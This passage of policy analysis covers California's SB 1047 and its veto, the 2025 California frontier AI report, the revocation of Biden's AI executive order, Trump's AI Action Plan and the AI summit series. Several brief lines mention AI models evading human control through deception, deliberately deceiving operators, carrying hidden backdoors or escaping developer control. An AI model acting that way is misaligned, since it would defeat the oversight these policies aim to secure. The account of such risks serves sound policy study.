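Suppose a laboratory plans to start training a chatbot in March 2026 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and cloud computing costs 75 cents per 10^18 FLOP. The run would cost $150 million, so the model would meet both of the bill's tests. At the same price, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $90 million and would not be covered. By March, the laboratory would need to have its protocol, its security measures and a way to shut the model down in place, along with a senior employee responsible for making sure staff follow the protocol.

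In July, tests show that the model gives biology students real help with making a pathogen. The laboratory can train the model to refuse such requests, test it again and release it if the remaining risk is reasonable. The laboratory makes that judgement itself and needs no licence or state approval. If it releases the model on 1 September, the signed statement is due by 1 October. If an engineer finds on a Monday morning in November that someone has copied the weights, the laboratory must tell the attorney general by Thursday morning.

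If the laboratory had neglected security and the theft led to damage, it would have faced a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, or $45 million for a later one. Both fines are small compared with the $500 million in damage that counts as a critical harm, so the laboratory would probably have worried more about the damages a court might award.

A startup that fine-tuned the chatbot for $2 million would not become a developer under the bill, because it would have to spend $22.5 million, at 75 cents per 10^18 FLOP, to reach the fine-tuning threshold. The drafters probably meant the original laboratory to remain responsible for the startup's version, but their definition of a derivative, read literally, includes a smaller fine-tune only if it cost more than $10 million. A court might have had to decide who was responsible.

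### The amendments and the votes

Wiener's bill went through ten amended versions, according to the legislature's log of actions, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Under the March version, a new state entity would have overseen the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Wiener later narrowed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers objected. He announced the largest changes on 15 August, many of them in response to Anthropic.

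| Before August | After August | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers signed a statement, with civil consequences only | Criminal liability for a false certificate |
| A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with the nine-member board | A dedicated regulator |
| Developers gave "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers took "reasonable care" | A standard that critics read as close to a guarantee |
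| Computing alone decided which fine-tuned models counted | The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million | Most of the risk for small companies that adapt models |
| The attorney general could seek fines before any harm | Fines required harm or an imminent threat | Most fines for careless testing that had not yet hurt anyone |

The last change probably weakened the bill most, because a fine that comes only after a disaster does little to deter a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. The attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction before any harm occurred, but would first need to learn of the violation, so the audits and whistleblower provisions became more important.

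The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists every member who voted. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the result as 41 to 9, which was probably an interim count. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate voted on it again the next day and passed it by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the log.

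The same log shows opposition growing as the text became milder. Nobody voted no in the Senate committees, and the Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. Assembly committees approved it by 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 in August. Some growth was to be expected, since more members vote on the floor than in a committee, but the two Senate floor votes are directly comparable. The second was 30 to 9, with eight more noes and only two fewer ayes. Most of the new no votes therefore came from senators who had not voted in May, and lobbyists won over very few of the bill's supporters.

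The Assembly vote split largely along party lines. Democrats backed the bill 46 to 7, and Republicans opposed it 9 to 2. Evan Low, who represented a Silicon Valley district, was among the seven Democrats who voted no.

### Supporters and opponents

Three nonprofits sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft it and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Encode Justice was a youth organisation. Economic Security California Action belonged to a network better known for promoting guaranteed incomes. Opponents focused on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and described the bill as an effective altruist project, but the coalition grew well beyond that movement. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA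 and the National Organization for Women wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support, as did more than 120 people from Hollywood.

The companies split unevenly over the bill. OpenAI opposed it on 21 August, after the main amendments, arguing that it would hurt innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Meta objected to the bill's effect on open models, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, suggested that it would put an end to them. Google and Microsoft asked for substantial changes. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

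Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, had also asked for substantial changes and got many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and still found parts of the text worrying or ambiguous. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI was building models on the same scale. He had called for AI regulation for years, but he was also suing OpenAI, so his support is hard to interpret. On 9 September, the day the bill reached the governor, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it.

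These positions only partly fit Wilson's theory. The bill concentrated costs on a few companies, and most of them resisted, as he would have predicted. But Anthropic and xAI supported the bill even though they would have borne the same costs, while Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought it on behalf of startups that it would rarely have covered. The investors had an indirect stake, because many of their startups build on Meta's free models and would lose that cheap source if liability led Meta to stop publishing weights. The investors may also have feared that legislators would later lower the thresholds. OpenAI's opposition also counts against the charge of regulatory capture.

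Meta's complaint had some basis in the text. The shutdown requirement did not cover published copies, but the bill still required the developer to test for what others might do to the model after release, and barred release if a modified version posed an unreasonable risk. Anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a safeguard that works well in a closed product may do little in an open one. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, replied that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers. He may be right about most models, but that doesn't help a company whose open model is dangerous without its safeguards.

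Computer scientists disagreed as sharply as the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford, Ion Stoica of Berkeley, and groups of researchers at the University of California and Caltech. Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography, and leave the underlying technology alone. The disagreement was partly about where danger comes from. Regulating applications makes sense if the danger lies in what people build with a general model, but it comes too late if the model itself can tell a novice how to make a weapon.

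The most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged a veto. They argued that the bill focused on extreme hypothetical risks and neglected harms AI was already causing. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill a day later. Her motives may have been mixed, since she and Wiener both represented San Francisco and many people there expected him to run for her seat.

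### Polls that disagreed by fifty points

Groups on both sides commissioned polls, and each side got the answer it wanted.

| Pollster and sponsor | Who answered | What the question emphasised | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation | Californians, late August | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes after a failure to take precautions | about 70% |
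| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | Californians | Tests and "reasonable safeguards" against power cuts and biological weapons | 77% |
| YouGov, for the Economic Security Project | Registered voters across the United States | Nearly the same wording | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | A new state agency, fines for small startups, and companies leaving the state | 28%, with 46% opposed |

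The two middle rows show how much the wording mattered. David Binder Research polled Californians and YouGov polled the whole country, but they asked almost identical questions and got almost the same results. The Chamber asked Californians about the same bill in different words and found support 49 points lower.

None of the questions was neutral. The three favourable ones described dangers and remedies but no costs or objections. The Chamber told respondents that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" and that "some say" such rules drive companies away. Its claim about fines was misleading for the final bill, which capped a first fine at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A $20 million fine would have required a model that cost $200 million to train, and few people would call a company that can spend that much a small startup. The Policy Institute's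 figures rose from about 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% at the end of August, but differences in the questions could explain some of the increase.

Most poll respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the interviewer told them. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but they are poor evidence that voters would have noticed a veto, let alone punished Newsom for one. A 2023 survey that asked 1,500 Californians how they felt about generative AI in general found a fairly even split, with 48% worried or pessimistic and 38% optimistic or excited.

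### Newsom's objections

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before his deadline. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him that session, and he signed more than a dozen.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols were necessary and that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power rather than by risk. He said smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions"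 of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom's point about small models was fair. A specialised biology model may need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP, and the fixed dollar floor would have kept it outside the law whatever the state agency decided. But this is an argument for covering more models, and Newsom vetoed the only bill before him that covered any of them for catastrophic risk. The false sense of security he warned about would justify the veto only if its harm outweighed the benefit of testing large models, and he offered no evidence that it would.

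Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored where a model is used works better for other harms. A model can wrongly refuse someone a loan or a job only if a bank or an employer uses it. But a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, so the danger depends on what the chatbot can do rather than where it is installed. Newsom's two complaints would also change the bill in opposite ways, since he faulted it for leaving out small models and for burdening large ones that do harmless work.

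Supporters also replied that nobody can measure the risk of a model that does not exist yet. A law that requires security and a shutdown procedure before training therefore has to use a proxy that developers can estimate in advance, such as computing power or cost. Testing can later separate the harmless models from the dangerous ones, and SB 1047 required it. Newsom's argument about evidence was stronger. In September 2024 little had been published on how much the newest models helped would-be attackers, although the bill would have produced some evidence by making developers record their tests and submit to audits.

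In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. An override was unlikely. Legislators had sixty calendar days, not counting joint recesses, to reconsider the bill (California State Assembly, 2024), and an override required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate but was six short of the two-thirds threshold in the Assembly, and legislators had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

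### Lobbying, party and the text

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. SB 53, the narrower successor law that he signed exactly a year later, kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so he probably did not veto SB 1047 because it used computing power as a trigger. If he had wanted only a broader or more flexible trigger, he could have asked Wiener for one while the legislature was still amending SB 1047.

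The evidence that lobbying influenced the veto is circumstantial but fairly strong. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) mentions "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley in its account of the decision. Newsom's first point in his veto message was that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At a technology conference twelve days earlier, he had expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of the opponents' main arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). None of this shows that anyone bought the decision, because a governor who sincerely feared losing the state's richest industry would have said and done the same things.

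In one month, the governor signed more than a dozen other AI bills, which he described as regulating "specific, known risks". That fits the preference he stated in the veto message, and it is some evidence against the view that he simply did what technology companies wanted. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that the governor's office also complained that SB 1047 fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution".

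Democrats had passed the bill and most Republicans who voted had opposed it, so party loyalty gave Newsom a reason to sign. But opposition from Pelosi, Lofgren and their colleagues made it politically safe for a Democrat to veto it. Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate who could expect to need Silicon Valley's donors, which may have influenced his decision, though this is hard to test.

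The industry's opposition probably mattered most, while opposition from Democrats in Congress and the bill's low public profile meant the veto carried little political risk. The flaws in the text gave Newsom respectable reasons for the veto, some of which he no doubt believed. It seems clearer that the lobbying succeeded with the governor and not with the legislature. After months of lobbying, the bill still passed both chambers by large majorities. Its opponents then had a month to persuade Newsom, who could stop it on his own.

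### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. He asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Safety advocates had reason to be suspicious, because Li had opposed SB 1047 and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. But the group consulted widely. Its draft was reviewed by Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, and by Stoica, who had opposed it. Deborah Raji, a researcher who had warned that licensing could entrench leading firms, helped write it. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received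 more than 60 comments.

The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but they did respond to Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. They wrote that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already occurred, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This definition weakened the case for waiting. They drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had revealed dangers that the companies played down in public.

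They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model also outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google found that one of its models had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, so it supported both Newsom's call for better science and Wiener's call for mandatory testing.

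Bommasani and colleagues agreed with Newsom that training computation should not be the only basis for a threshold, because it predicts risk poorly and developers keep learning to do more with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a small organisation could produce an influential model. But the researchers also noted that developers can calculate training computation with fairly well-established methods, and can do so before the model exists. They suggested using it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. SB 1047 had used it in much that way, but imposed a full set of duties on every model that the filter caught.

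The group's recommendations kept the parts of the bill that produce information. They included public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Disclosure seemed clearly necessary because major developers had averaged only 31% on an index of openness about how they reduced risks, and 15% for openness about the effects of their models. The group did not recommend a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

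Some of the federal work Newsom had relied on in 2024 had since become less certain. He had cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance as one of the efforts that made a hasty state law unnecessary. Wiener's bill had also told developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it had taken its computing threshold from Biden's order. President Trump had rescinded that order by the time Bommasani and colleagues published their report.

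## The revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, but only a few paragraphs placed duties on AI companies. In most of the rest, Biden instructed his own officials to study, write or propose something, usually by a deadline.

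### Duties for companies and tasks for officials

The companies' duties applied to any "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

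Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report regularly on their training runs and how they protected the runs and the resulting weights from theft. The companies also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidelines for these tests, companies had to share any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves.

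Until the department chose its own criteria, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general training threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, but the lower threshold would still have covered some fairly small projects.

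None of this required a licence or allowed an official to stop a release. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Biden used a different emergency law to have the department propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those rules would not bind companies until they were final.

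The order gave officials a much longer list of tasks. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on generative AI and red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological and other threats, and the Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Other officials had to study models with published weights and draft a national security memorandum. The White House science office had to design a screening system so that companies making custom DNA could spot customers trying to buy parts of a dangerous pathogen. Federal agencies would then require the laboratories they funded to buy only from suppliers that used the system.

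### The campaign for repeal

Opponents concentrated on the reporting duty. Two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of Charles Koch's political network, filed requests for government records on why he had used emergency powers. Americans for Prosperity's announcement, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), described AI as "a reality, not an emergency". Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) reported that by January 2024 technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the use of the Defense Production Act. The critics included Senator Mike Rounds, Schumer's Republican ally on AI, who had a Horizon fellow in his office. If the fellowships were meant to win his support for the administration's approach, they did not win it for the most important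 provision.

House Republicans held a hearing on the subject in March. According to the House transcript, the opening speaker said Congress had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified that the order could undermine the national framework the country needed, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

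The legal objection was plausible but not decisive. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, relied on a section of the act that lets the president collect information to assess the industries that support national defence. The passage it quoted does not mention an emergency. The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable. This argument explains the questions about security and reliability well, but it explains the question about self-replication less well because that question has more to do with public safety than with military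 supply. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, was still discussing how a president could lawfully apply the act to AI in the month Trump revoked the order, which made the question moot.

Trump had promised to repeal the order at a rally in late 2023 (Defense One, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform on 8 July, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republicans would instead support AI development based on free speech and "Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention training runs, red-teaming or the Defense Production Act.

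In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Thierer blamed Biden, arguing that such a long unilateral order had politicised AI and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. The timing offers some support, since Republicans who had been working with Democrats on AI soon began attacking the order. But no AI bill was close to passing when Biden issued it.

A narrower version of Thierer's complaint seems right. Biden's order combined rules on frontier models with commitments to racial equity, labour unions and consumer protection. This gave more groups a reason to support the order, but it also let Republicans with no opinion on red-teaming oppose all of it as left-wing. A separate order on national security might have attracted less attention. It might still have been revoked, because the industry objected mainly to the reporting duty itself.

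### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 presidential actions. The AI order follows orders on environmental justice and pandemic vaccination rules and precedes one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The introduction attacks diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The new administration did not have to explain why the government should stop collecting the results of tests of AI models for biological weapons risks.

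Revoking Biden's order did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under it, so Trump signed a second order on 23 January. Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published a week later, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three of his advisers, including the special adviser for AI and crypto, had to review all these actions and identify any that might conflict with that policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

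The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The word "safe" appears in Trump's order only once, in the title of Biden's order. But the review did not require agencies to discard work just because Biden had asked for it. Officials could defend a testing programme by arguing that it helped American companies or protected the country, and several programmes survived with roughly that justification.

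### What became of the order's products

The revocation affected completed reports least, because they were already public. The Commerce Department's July 2024 study of open-weight models had recommended monitoring the risks rather than restricting the models' publication, which hardly conflicted with Trump's policy. Defense One also credited the order with a final rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A final rule remains in force until an agency changes it through new rulemaking or a court or Congress overturns it.

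The reporting requirement had made less progress. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. It did not propose a permanent rule until September. Under that rule, companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A laboratory that decided in March to start a training run above 10^26 operations in July would have had to notify the bureau in its first-quarter report and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports with nothing new in them. Biological models would have had a separate survey.

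Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the press release that the rule would help the government keep pace with the technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the bureau to withdraw it, arguing that it would add red tape, deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The bureau had promised to keep the reports confidential, which partly addresses the concern about trade secrets, but a government database of the leading laboratories' plans would have attracted spies.

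The public comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump therefore inherited a survey and a proposal, with no regulation to repeal. If the bureau had finished the rule early in 2024, his administration would have needed a new rulemaking to undo it. A rule completed in the last months of the year would have been easier to undo, since Congress can cancel recent rules by simple majority if the new president agrees.

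The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left much of the legal power to do so in place. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act and on an older order, Executive Order 13603, that delegated powers under the act. That order was not among the 78 actions revoked. A later president could therefore restart the surveys quickly, as long as Congress kept renewing the act.

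The budget office's AI memoranda are the clearest case of rewriting. In April 2025 the office rescinded both of Biden's memoranda and issued two replacements. A White House fact sheet, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, described the replacements as a fundamental shift. But the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* found that they kept much of the old structure, including governance boards, public inventories of AI uses and minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies also still had to appoint a chief AI officer, which at least 57 had done by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

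Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had set rules for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and Trump's OMB combined these into one category called "high-impact AI". According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), an agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and plan how to reduce the risks. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who oversee it, collect feedback from users and the public, and offer people a timely human review of decisions. The emphasis also shifted. Biden's OMB had expected chief AI officers to manage risk as well as promote AI, while the fact sheet on Trump's policy described them as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper" but that it remained to be seen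 how faithfully agencies would follow them.

Unlike the memoranda, NIST's guidance was voluntary, so opponents of regulation had little to repeal. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, also predated Biden's order, which had asked only for a companion guide on generative AI. The new administration kept the framework but later called for NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump's first-day order had similarly left Biden's national security memorandum on AI in place, while sending all of Biden's national security memoranda for review.

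### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they praised Trump for rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order itself had regulated very little. They also proposed repealing federal rules that hindered AI and reviewing the previous administration's consumer protection investigations for theories of liability that burdened AI companies.

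Further on, the plan contains a good deal that safety advocates had been asking for. The table compares it with the 2023 order.

| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Companies report them to the government | No reporting duty |
| Dangerous capabilities | Companies hand over red-team results | A federal centre tests frontier models in partnership with developers |
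| Interpretability and control | Evading human control is listed as a danger | A defence research agency leads a programme to study both |
| Made-to-order DNA | Federally funded laboratories use suppliers that follow a screening framework | The same basic requirement, with enforcement in place of voluntary assurances |
| Open-weight models | A study of benefits and risks | Active encouragement |
| Foreign access to computing | Cloud companies report foreign training runs | Stricter enforcement of chip export controls, possibly with location checks |
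| Equity and civil rights | A guiding principle | Deleted from NIST's framework |

The federal centre was the US safety institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. It was to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to check foreign models for flaws or hidden backdoors. Trump's advisers reasoned that because American models were the most capable, any dangers found in them would probably show what adversaries would soon have. They also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work.

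Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and control research looks for ways to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to. The advisers wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this made the systems hard to trust in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. Safety researchers had made nearly the same argument for years, though they were often more worried about a model that deliberately deceives its operators. The plan's list of national security risks from frontier models omits loss of control, which Biden had included in the definition of the models his order covered.

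Readers of the plan drew very different conclusions. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wanted. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the evaluation of frontier models first among the recommendations that he and his colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI welcomed. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. This qualification is important because the plan recommends actions and does not itself require companies to do anything.

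### Whether function changed as much as rhetoric

The change in rhetoric was plain. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", as CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) reported. A month later NIST instructed partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

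The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on US-European relations, nevertheless argued that the headlines exaggerated the retreat. It pointed to the budget office's rules for high-impact AI and the plan to test frontier models, and advised Europeans to talk to American officials about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety instead of "AI safety". The stricter proposal on DNA screening is probably the best evidence for this view, because an administration that cared only about speed would have had no reason to replace voluntary assurances with enforcement.

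The memoranda are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem. They govern how agencies use AI, for example in deciding who receives a benefit, and don't address the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* also found continuity between the two administrations, but its examples were faster adoption of AI in government, quicker permits and support for chip factories, none of which protects people from dangerous models.

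Changes in wording can also change an agency's work over time. If NIST stops asking for expertise in AI safety, it may attract fewer people who have it, and those who remain may avoid projects they expect their superiors to dislike. Amit Elazari, who runs a policy intelligence company and welcomed the change in direction, told CyberScoop that security protections still had a place if they served national competitiveness. By that standard, tests for cyberattacks are easy to defend, but tests for harms with no foreign adversary behind them, including an American model escaping its developer's control, are harder to justify.

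The largest practical change was the end of compulsory reporting. Biden's order required companies to disclose their test results, even embarrassing ones, whereas under the plan CAISI would learn about unreleased models only from developers who chose to cooperate. The government had carried out only one survey, so in practice it lost less than this change suggests. But outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold, so Biden's officials had written the requirement mainly for later models. Trump revoked the order at about the time the first of those models appeared.

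Opponents of regulation still cared whether testing was voluntary or compulsory. In May 2026, the White House was considering a voluntary framework for testing models. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly warned Trump that the framework could work like a licensing system and that a future administration might easily make it mandatory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

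## How safety institutes and AI summits were repositioned

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. After Seoul, severe harm from frontier models took up much less of the agenda. The British and American safety institutes meanwhile dropped the word "safety" from their names.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

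| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Agenda | Severe risks from frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Access, skills, development, with safety as one of seven themes |
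| Commitments on severe risk | Joint study of the risks | Companies set their own danger thresholds and promise to stop if they cannot stay below them | None beyond noting the earlier ones | No binding or measurable ones |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); 16 companies | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China |

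The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the four. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. If they could not, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company chose its own thresholds, and no one had the power to enforce them. But outsiders could compare a company's later conduct with its published framework, and the White House commitments of 2023 had mostly lacked such a document. In a statement that China did not sign, ministers also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

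The Paris summit did not produce those thresholds. By then most of the large American companies had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft, and no one in Paris was responsible for assessing the frameworks' quality. In their statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and then addressed the digital divide, market concentration, jobs and energy use.

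The scientific work of the Bletchley programme had continued. Days before the Paris summit, about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, with an advisory panel from thirty countries. According to Rachovitsa, the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on whole societies, such as unemployment. Governments therefore had a better account of severe risk in Paris than at either earlier summit, but did less to address it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

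The French organisers did not see the Paris summit as a retreat from safety. They treated safety as part of "trust", one of five themes, and argued that countries without a leading AI company had other urgent worries, above all dependence on a few foreign firms. They launched a foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million in initial pledges. They also wanted investment in France, and President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of it. The government had an obvious commercial motive in wanting data centres, but that does not make its concern about dependence wrong.

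India made a similar case on behalf of poorer countries a year later. Its government organised the summit around people, planet and progress, and argued that AI's benefits should reach people who have no computing power and whose languages the main models handle badly. Later figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI support the point about computing power. The panel reported in 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN consultation that received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

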